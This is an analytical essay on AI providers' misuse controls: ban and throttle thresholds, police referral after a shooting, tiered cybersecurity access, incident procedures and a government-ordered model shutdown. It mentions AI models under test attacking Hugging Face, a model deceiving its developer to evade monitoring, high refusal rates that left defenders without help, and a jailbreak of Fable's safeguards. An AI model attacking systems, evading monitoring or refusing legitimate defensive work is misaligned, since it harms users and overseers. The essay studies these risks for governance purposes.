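Throttling is better than doing nothing when 5*p* is greater than 0.2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 4%. A ban is better than throttling when 5*p* is greater than 0.8(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 14%.

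If the provider could only ban an account or do nothing, it should ban when the probability of misuse is above about 9%. If it can also throttle the account, it should start throttling at 4% and ban only at a probability higher than about 9%. O'Brien and colleagues make this argument for having more tools than shutdown, and the same reasoning applies here to a single account.

The thresholds fall quickly as the stakes rise. In this table, the loss from a wrongful ban stays at 1. Throttling still prevents half the harm, and wrongful throttling causes a fifth of the loss of a wrongful ban.

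| Harm that a ban would prevent | Throttle above | Ban above |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 29% | 62% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 13.8% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 0.16% |

The threshold for a ban depends only on the ratio of the possible harm from misuse to the harm from a wrongful ban. If a hospital depended on the model and a wrongful ban did it a harm of 10 instead of 1, a possible harm of 10 from misuse would belong in the top row, and the provider should be 62% sure before it bans the hospital. If a wrongful ban does a harm of 1 and misuse could do 1,000, a ban is justified at odds of roughly one in 600. Anthropic's decision to ban biologists whose intentions it couldn't determine makes sense on this reasoning, although the company didn't present it as a calculation.

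The type of misuse matters as much as the stakes. In the earlier example with a harm of 10, if throttling a spammer prevents 90% of the harm, it is the best choice when the probability of misuse is between 2% and 44%. If the misuser needs only one answer and throttling prevents just 5% of the harm, it is never the best choice, and the provider should do nothing below 9% and ban the user above it. Throttling is worth considering only if the share of the harm it prevents is larger than the share of a ban's cost that it imposes.

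If a provider followed this rule and banned every account with exactly a 14% chance of misuse, 86 of every 100 people it banned would be innocent. The bans would still be justified under the rule, because its calculation includes harm to the misusers' victims as well as losses to customers. But a customer could fairly object that a 14% chance of misuse isn't proof.

Having someone read the conversations is usually better than acting on such a number. Suppose the provider briefly suspends the account, a loss of 0.1 if the user is innocent, and a reviewer then reaches the right answer. The expected loss is 0.1(1 − *p*). Ignoring the reviewer's time, this is better than throttling or banning at every probability below 100%, and better than doing nothing when the probability is above about 1%. Throttling is therefore best used on accounts that nobody has time to review.

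Review is also most useful when the provider would otherwise struggle to choose between throttling an account and banning it. In the earlier example of a monitor that waits for three flags, 14% of the accounts on the review list belonged to misusers, so an account picked at random from the list would fall almost exactly at the threshold between the two sanctions.

Before using a classifier's score in this rule, providers would have to check past scores against cases that people had investigated, because a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine out of ten accounts with that score are misusers. Restricting an account also prevents less harm if the misuser can replace it the next day, so every threshold should then be higher.

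### Sanctions that pass through a downstream developer

When a developer buys access and serves its own customers, the provider may see only one account for thousands of people. Anthropic's policy covers those customers as well as the developer.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 end users and the provider is certain that one of them is a misuser. On the illustrative figures above, cutting off the developer prevents harm of 10 but causes the other users a total loss of 999. If that is the provider's only option, it would have to ignore the misuse unless the possible harm were about a hundred times greater. If it can block just the misuser, the other users lose nothing.

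Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises developers to give each end user an identifier and keep a record linking it to their requests. Developers can pass the identifier to Anthropic, which can then locate violations more precisely. Anthropic asks developers to hash identifiers first. A cryptographic hash turns text, such as an account name, into a string of fixed length. The same name always gives the same string, but no one can easily recover the name from the string. Anthropic can tell the developer that the user behind a certain string has broken the rules, but only the developer knows who that user is.

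Hashing protects some identifiers better than others. A hashed email address is less private than it seems, because anyone who has a list of email addresses can hash them all and look for a match. A random number for each user is safer, but it gives the same person unrelated identifiers in two developers' products, so a provider that blocks that person in one won't recognise them in the other.

Anthropic also suggests that developers require people to sign up before using Claude, and warn, throttle or suspend those who repeatedly break the rules. Developers can go further by limiting users to a set list of prompts or having their own staff review flagged requests.

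These measures are suggestions, and passing identifiers is optional. But a developer that fails to comply with Anthropic's terms may lose its own access, so misuse by one end user can still leave a whole company without the model. OpenAI's customers face a similar risk if they don't send identifiers.

The threat of losing access over a user's misuse gives developers a reason to watch their users, whom they often know better than the provider does. But it is hard on a small company that has had no chance to find the misuser. It also works only on honest developers. A dishonest one could give a blocked user a new identifier, and the provider would then have to suspect the developer.

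### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

A provider can also cut off some of a large customer's services. On 25 September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Seven weeks earlier, *The Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, had reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls.

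Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Brad Smith, the company's president, told staff that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The reviewers used Microsoft's business records and did not open the ministry's content. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions but kept its other contracts with the ministry, including those for cybersecurity.

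Microsoft acted because journalists alleged that a customer was misusing its services. After the accusation, Microsoft was able to confirm part of the story from its billing and storage records. A provider that has promised not to read a customer's data may have no way of learning how the customer uses its services except through such outside reports. The same would be true of an AI company whose business customers hold their own logs.

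Microsoft could decide whether its own services were used for the surveillance, but cutting off access may not have stopped it. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

Anthropic and OpenAI can both set special rules for governments. Anthropic's policy forbids tracking people's communications without their consent, but the company may agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI requires its review and approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses. An outsider who learns what an agency is doing with either company's models may therefore not be able to tell whether the agency has broken a rule.

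### The Tumbler Ridge shooting and referral to the police

A ban protects a provider's service but does not stop the banned user from harming people offline. When a user poses that danger, the provider has to decide whether to call the police.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. The company confirmed that its staff had considered referring the account to the police and decided against it, according to the Canadian news channel CP24 (2026).

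OpenAI's vice-president of global policy told Canada's AI minister in a letter that automated software had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had to decide whether the account broke the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They banned it but didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a police referral.

The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT either. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who opened new accounts, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public.

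O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company treats the risk as imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of repeat offenders and regular checks on the thresholds its software uses.

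It is unclear when OpenAI changed its criteria. O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", and Global News asked for the exact date after similar questions had gone unanswered. If the change came before the shooting, OpenAI already had an old case on file that met its new standard. In March the minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). A provider that lowers its threshold for calling the police should probably reassess previously flagged messages without being asked.

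Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police already knew the household from several mental health calls. They had also seized guns from the home and later returned them to their lawful owner. A relative told *The Globe and Mail* that this happened about a month before the shooting. A report from OpenAI in June 2025 might have affected the decision to return the guns. But the police had not established where the main weapon used at the school came from, so keeping the seized guns might not have prevented the shooting.

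The case against reporting more people to the police is that most of those reported will be harmless. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argued that AI companies should instead be more open about how they make these decisions. At the time, OpenAI's standard for a referral was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

Under the earlier rule, a looser standard could quickly produce false reports. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a referral prevents 10,000 units of harm if the user is a real attacker, and a police visit does 20 units of harm to an innocent person. A referral is then worthwhile if the chance that the user is an attacker is above 0.2%, which means accepting about 500 visits to innocent people for each attacker. If the police could stop only one attack in ten, the threshold would rise to 2%, or about 50 visits. Many of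 those visited would be people in distress or writers of violent fiction, and the harm of a visit includes the chance that it goes badly.

Under OpenAI's current process, which it described in April 2026, trained staff read each flagged conversation in context. A few cases go on to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

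In its post of 30 October, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or just over two a day. Bot Mutiny notes that the post gave no breakdown, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, observed that there was no earlier figure to compare it with. The number doesn't show how many of the people referred were considered dangerous by the police, or how many cases OpenAI considered and dropped. The company plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

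The same post announced limits on answers about violence. ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct past mass attacks in detail or explain how the attackers got their weapons, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It will also be more cautious with anyone whose recent chats show warning signs. Under the first limit, historians and journalists will lose some answers, but no one has to judge whether a particular user is dangerous.

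The public rules still give little guidance on when a provider must call the police. Both companies' usage policies commit them to reporting child sexual abuse material, but neither mentions reporting a planned shooting. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, argues that restricting who may use chatbots wouldn't settle what a company must do when its software detects alarming behaviour. According to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols in April and began work on a report.

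A court may be the first to decide whether AI companies have a duty to warn the police. In September 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company had flagged the account and chosen not to tell the police. No court has tested the claims or ever applied such a duty to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). If the province wins, providers will have a strong reason to report borderline cases, since they could be liable for not reporting them.

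## Stronger capabilities for verified users, and their withdrawal

Under trusted access, a provider withholds a capability by default and gives it only to users it has verified, whereas a ban removes one user's access to the whole service. Much of this effort has gone into cybersecurity, where much of the work is dual-use. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". That user may intend to fix the code or to break into a system that runs it. Refusing such requests denies help to defenders, but answering them also helps attackers.

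A provider can use an identity check to confirm who a user is, but the check does little to show that, for example, a bank has agreed to let that user attack its servers. The provider therefore also has to rely on users' promises and on monitoring.

### Separate models or a permission check

A provider can build two models, one with the dangerous capability and one without it, and give only vetted users access to the first. Or it can run a single model and check whether the user is authorized to use the capability each time a request requires it.

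Separate models give better protection if the public one lacks the capability, because a jailbreak can't bring out a skill the model doesn't have. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing it, so training that skill out of the public model would probably make it worse at programming. The provider also has to test and run two models.

A permission check is cheaper and more flexible, since the provider can grant or cancel permission without changing the model. Its weakness is that the model answering every public request has the full capability, and only refusals and filters prevent users without permission from using it.

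OpenAI gives some vetted users its general models with fewer safeguards, and gives others a specialised model. At first, the specialised models were not very different in ability from the general ones. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5, its public general model, on every cybersecurity test.

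### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Teams that needed a more permissive model than the one verified users had could ask to join an invitation-only programme. In April the company introduced another permissive model, at first only for vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

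By May there were three levels of access, and OpenAI published examples of how each responded to the same kinds of request. The default GPT-5.5 refused to write a working demonstration of a published software flaw and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the demonstration but refused to try the attack on a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber tried the attack when asked. The levels thus followed the steps of a security test, from studying a flaw to exploiting it on a running system.

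In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme under the name Daybreak, which it also uses for its cybersecurity products. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models with looser safeguards, for work such as analysing malware or responding to attacks. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for approved organisations that do penetration testing or develop exploits. At the time, many defenders were complaining of high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

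OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each configuration completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. The general GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. Daybreak Blue removed the filters around Sol, but the rate rose only to 2.0% because the model itself still refused requests. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and the new GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

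The test contained only advanced requests, and Blue is meant for more ordinary defensive work, so those percentages don't mean it is useless. They do show that removing filters does little for a user if the provider has also trained the model to refuse. The test didn't measure whether OpenAI can tell which users should get the 95% version.

GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on one benchmark of turning known flaws into working exploits, but Sol did better on a harder exploit test under the standard limits, and on a test of finding flaws and reporting them well. The gap in ability has since widened. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November, outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). Mistakenly approving an attacker for GPT-6 Cyber would therefore give them a model that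 is more capable as well as less likely to refuse.

### What each tier unlocks

The table follows the help page OpenAI published for Daybreak at the end of November 2026. "Reduced" means the model refuses less cybersecurity work, not that it has no safeguards.

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced | Reduced |
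| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Reduced |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, after separate approval |

OpenAI forbids users at every tier from testing systems unless they own them or have explicit permission. Members also can't resell their access or use it in products for their own customers. Businesses that want to serve outside customers must go through a separate partner programme.

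At the higher tier, these rules depend more on whether the work is authorised than on the technique involved. In one of OpenAI's August examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write a tool for getting past a Mac's protection of stored secrets, while the three other configurations refused. Both hired testers and thieves may need such a tool. OpenAI requires legal attestations and monitors use, but a member who lies about having permission may get a lot of help before anyone notices.

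Vetting the user doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within the agreed limits. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry a risk of misalignment as well as misuse, and encourages customers to run them in isolated environments and review risky actions automatically. For GPT-6 Cyber, it added training on which parts of a company's systems the model may access.

### Identity checks and hardware keys

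An individual applicant for Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and pass an identity check. OpenAI doesn't offer the scheme in every region. Applicants must also turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter login setting, and register a physical security key that meets the FIDO2 standard. The key holds a secret that can't be copied off it and proves to OpenAI's server that the person logging in has the device. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count.

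OpenAI introduced the login rules in steps. From 1 June it required Advanced Account Security for individuals using its most permissive cyber models. In August it announced that all individual accounts in Daybreak would need hardware keys from 1 September. Existing individual users have until 1 October to meet the requirements or lose access, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting page.

Organisations follow a separate process. In May OpenAI let them attest that their own login system resisted phishing, instead of enrolling each person in Advanced Account Security. This is easier for a company with hundreds of staff, but OpenAI then relies on the company to decide which employees to trust and to keep their accounts safe.

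If a provider checks identity only once, anyone who later takes over a verified account is treated as verified too. A physical key makes it much harder to take over an account with a stolen password, but it can't stop a verified user from misusing the account.

### Turning access on for a project or a request

Approval alone doesn't change how OpenAI's models respond. For API customers, an owner of the approved organisation must also turn on Daybreak for a project other than the default one. Where a model requires it, as GPT-6.1 Terra does, each request must also specify Daybreak, or the model applies its standard safeguards. In Codex, a workspace owner enables access for chosen users, who must then turn Daybreak on themselves.

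This is a permission check of the kind described above. It shows only that the project and user have approval, and can't confirm that the request concerns a system they are allowed to test.

Still, the switches limit the damage from mistakes and theft. A company can give Daybreak to its internal security team while its customer service software keeps the usual safeguards. In its June overview, OpenAI had told customers to reserve an entire organisation or workspace for trusted access. With project-level control, someone who steals a key from an ordinary project gains no special access.

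A key from an enabled project is more valuable to a thief. OpenAI therefore accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses, so a stolen key alone would not work from anywhere else. Customers who use the model with zero data retention must also set up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system for monitoring conversations without showing them to its staff. Johnson reports that OpenAI has also added further account checks and monitors high-risk requests more closely.

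### Who received GPT-6 Astra's full capabilities

On 1 September, two days before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that only a small group of "alpha testers" would get the model's full cybersecurity capabilities. The group was made up of people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders couldn't judge how it had chosen them.

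Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the general version of Astra could review code and write patches but would refuse to write working demonstrations of flaws. OpenAI had said that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. At the end of November, Blue still did not reduce Astra's refusals unless the member's organisation also had Red, though OpenAI said it was working on this. Organisations approved for Red could use Astra with fewer refusals, so access had spread beyond the original testers, but mostly to businesses.

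OpenAI's published exploit results for Astra describe a model most customers can't use, because the company ran those tests with Blue access instead of the default safeguards. Three months later, a Blue member outside a Red-approved organisation still had the default safeguards.

### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

Anthropic gives the strongest version of its technology to selected partners. In April 2026 it limited Mythos Preview to a group of technology and cybersecurity companies because of the model's hacking abilities. It was the first AI company to restrict a new model this way, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

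In June Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a narrower group. Anthropic had pitched Fable as a safer version of Mythos (Winnipeg Free Press, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026), but the two share an underlying model. The split therefore resembles OpenAI's use of different safeguards on one model more than a design in which the public model lacks the capability. Users who get past Fable's safeguards may be able to do much of what Mythos allows, which helps explain why Anthropic set Fable's filters so cautiously.

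Sometimes the government, rather than the provider, decides which customers get access. In late June, OpenAI said it would offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the Trump administration, on the same day that the government let Mythos 5 return to a few cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Matt O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI agreed to the restriction as a temporary step and said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

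At both companies, verified independent professionals get more freedom with models below the top of the range. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program loosens filters on Opus and Sonnet models, and Daybreak Blue does the same on GPT-6 Sol and Luna. This is a sensible compromise if the older or smaller models can handle most defensive work, but it puts individuals at a disadvantage on the hardest problems.

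### How members lose access

A member can lose Daybreak approval by turning off Advanced Account Security, removing their last qualifying key or moving to an ineligible plan. They keep their ChatGPT account and chats. After fixing the problem, the member has to reapply and may be refused. If the problem was account security, they also have to verify their identity again.

Users can lose access because a provider retires a model. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027 and has told the remaining customers to move to the most capable cyber model available to them. A member can also fall behind without formally losing access. In August, Blue loosened the safeguards on OpenAI's leading general model, but it doesn't loosen them for GPT-6.2 Astra.

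Members can also be removed for misuse. They agree to a Cyber Abuse Policy that forbids dual-use work done with malicious intent, without permission, or beyond the permission given. A penetration tester who goes beyond what a contract allows can therefore break the policy even when using the same techniques as in the authorized work.

A provider may also change the terms. In late October 2026, OpenAI began telling Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some users were angry because they feared their work would train models that competed with their businesses. Fouad Matin, safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still opt out of model training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Security researchers therefore get fewer refusals but less privacy than the opt-out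 seems to promise.

Some members lost access through no fault of their own. Around 19 August, users reported in a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, that they had lost their approval without warning. One had received access eight days earlier, and another had used it for a single day. OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users" and that they would need to verify their identity again.

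Several of them reported that the new check failed or wouldn't start, and some said that three failures had blocked them from trying again. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user who had had access for more than a month says they were told to reapply and were then found ineligible. Support staff said they couldn't restore the old approval or change the new result. OpenAI's help page confirms that support can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

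The help page also gives a slightly different account, saying that OpenAI "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access from affected" accounts, and it apologises for the error. This suggests that the original checks may have let through people who did not meet the requirements, which would explain why some failed the second time. But the forum posts also describe faults in the new process, and OpenAI has not said how many people were ineligible and how many were wrongly rejected. Both groups would have received much the same message.

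### Whether vetting favours large organisations

When OpenAI widened access in April, Matin said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, Axios reported. OpenAI has since made some such choices. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, although OpenAI says that some may get access as an exception. It also considers each applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a firm protecting millions of computers will show more easily than someone working alone.

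Vetting favours large organisations even without such a rule, because one review can cover many users. If a careful review takes ten hours, that is three minutes per user for a company with 200 security staff, but the full ten hours for an independent researcher. Ansari makes a related point about AI customers in general. Identity checks are easier to carry out on companies that buy large amounts of computing power to train models, because they are few and easy to identify, than on the senders of huge numbers of small, often automated API requests.

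The larger customer isn't necessarily safer. In three minutes per person, the provider learns almost nothing about any particular employee, and thieves have more accounts to attack. But the customer does have a contract, a reputation and a security team, which can investigate if something goes wrong.

The argument for vetting individuals is that it makes misuse traceable and a ban harder to escape, since a new account needs another identity check and another key. But vetting will also shut out some honest people. If 10,000 people apply, 50 of them attackers, and the checks reject 80% of the attackers and 10% of everyone else, the provider keeps out 40 attackers and 995 honest applicants. With these invented numbers, vetting is worthwhile only if giving one attacker access does at least about 25 times as much harm as turning away one honest applicant. That seems likely for a model that can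 break into well-protected systems, and much less likely for one that helps people read malware.

In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for smaller defenders, with priority for water and electricity companies, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It had by then approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, but it didn't say how many had applied. A week later, OpenAI said it would approve every verified government entity for Blue, at half the standard price. These measures address the complaint about cost better than the complaint about eligibility, because independent researchers still can't apply for Red.

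Vetting also works badly in an emergency, because a company under attack can't wait for its application to be approved. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to defend itself, but the models refused, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model. Providers could reduce this problem by approving likely victims in advance or by offering a fast temporary route, though attackers would try to use the fast route too.

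Attackers could also use Hugging Face's alternative. If freely available models are nearly as good as the restricted ones, vetting does little to hold attackers back, and exclusion does little harm to honest researchers. Both effects grow as the gap between the models widens. The argument for giving individuals a way to qualify for Red, for instance through a record of responsibly reported flaws, therefore gets stronger as that gap widens.

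## Taking a whole model offline

Withdrawing a model is the bluntest of the five kinds of deployment correction because every user loses access, including those who did nothing wrong. A provider that works out its procedure during an emergency may act too late or too broadly. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that providers make most decisions beforehand, in a procedure with four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up.

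### The four stages

In the preparation stage, the provider works out how its model could contribute to a catastrophe and sets triggers for action. For biological weapons, a trigger might be clear evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that requires the same skills to design. If that happened, the provider would call an emergency meeting, keep the model running only for safety-critical customers, and move everyone else to the previous generation until it had fixed the problem.

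The provider also decides who may shut down a model. O'Brien and colleagues don't recommend a particular division of authority, but they describe the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line stop it. Amazon gives its support agents a similar power to pull a defective product from sale. Sharing authority this widely makes it less likely that a real emergency goes unanswered, but more likely that someone shuts down a model without good reason.

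Staff sort monitoring alerts into real incidents, approved activity such as a penetration test, and false alarms. They escalate serious cases to the head of security. In one scenario, software cuts off the API for all but a short list of essential customers because users marked more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. The security team then turns the model off overnight.

Execution involves containment, which limits the immediate damage (for example, by closing an account), and remediation, which fixes the cause and may mean retraining the model. If a user has already circulated a pathogen design, containment has failed, but remediation can still stop the next user from getting one. As part of execution, the provider also alerts the government and any other developers whose models may have the same weakness.

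The provider contacts safety-critical customers first and helps them switch to a fallback, while an email and a public announcement may be enough for ordinary subscribers. Keeping approved customers connected isn't always safe. In another of the paper's scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to defeat a company's filters, and the company cuts off even its approved customers because the attackers could hack into their accounts.

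In the follow-up stage, the provider tests the repaired model, ideally with outside auditors, before restoring it. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has shown it could cause a catastrophe, and they think some models should never return. The provider also reviews why its planning missed the problem. It may owe refunds or service credits, and should work out their cost in advance so that the expense doesn't discourage it from taking a model offline.

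### OpenAI's incident procedure

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, summarises an internal plan for AI safety incidents. The table compares the framework's section on incidents with the older proposal.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Thresholds set in advance for each threat | Staff assess whether an event counts as an incident and how severe it is |
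| Who decides | Named in the plan, with a chain of command if leaders are unavailable | The plan covers which internal teams to notify |
| Fallback for customers | Agreed in advance, especially for safety-critical uses | Not mentioned |
| Notice | Critical customers first, then others; also governments and other developers | Authorities, where the law requires it; others where advisable |
| Restoring service | After testing, ideally by outsiders | A longer-term fix for the cause; no conditions for restoring a model |
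| Review | After every incident | "If needed" |

A hospital can't find out from the public summary of OpenAI's plan how much warning it would get before a model was withdrawn, or which model would replace it. The full plan may contain details that the summary omits, and most of the incidents it covers wouldn't require withdrawing a model.

### What the law requires after a serious incident

OpenAI wrote its framework partly to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. Both require providers to report certain incidents.

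The Californian law requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and deaths or injuries caused by theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

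The EU's AI Act applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must record serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives deadlines for the first report:

| Type of incident | Days after the provider learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---:|
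| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 |

Under the code, the final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

Neither law makes a provider shut a model down automatically after an incident. But since August 2026, the Commission has been able to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine providers that don't comply.

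These reporting duties mostly concern harm that has already happened. A jailbreak that had hurt nobody would probably not be reportable under either law. The US government based its case against Fable 5 on such a jailbreak and used export controls to act.

### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. According to a source close to Anthropic quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government about the planned release several times, and the government had not objected.

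Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday during a White House call about something else. Officials asked him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models. Axios reports that at least five more companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

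On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. This left little time for the staged notice that O'Brien and colleagues recommend.

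Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the government had already lost trust in Anthropic over its growing list of Mythos users, which included a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The company widely reported to be the one involved denied any such links. According to the *Post*, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. Amazon's report may therefore have triggered the order without being its only cause.

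### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

The order was an "is-informed letter", which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even if the technology never leaves the country.

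Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American. A network address or payment card suggests where someone is, but is weak evidence of their citizenship. If 300,000 of a model's users were foreign nationals, a check that correctly identified 99% of them would still have left 3,000 with access. Each of those could have put the company in breach of an order that threatened civil and criminal penalties.

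Anthropic could in principle have kept access open for a short list of verified American organisations, especially for Mythos 5, whose users it already knew, but those organisations also had foreign employees. When the government let Mythos 5 return to some partners, it specifically exempted their foreign staff and Anthropic's in its letter.

Mayer Brown calls the letter's legal basis novel. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote access to software as outside export controls when no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The letter also applied to every foreigner, although it relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

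By the end of June, a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

### What the jailbreak revealed

Anthropic said on 12 June that the reported technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In one case described in Amazon's report, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

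Anthropic later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. These tests are good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

They are weaker evidence about what else the technique could have unlocked. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from Mythos's hacking abilities, so an official could reasonably worry that a technique that exposed minor flaws on Thursday might expose serious ones a week later. Anthropic answered that the technique had reached only the filters' safety margin. It says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

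Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions any defender might ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

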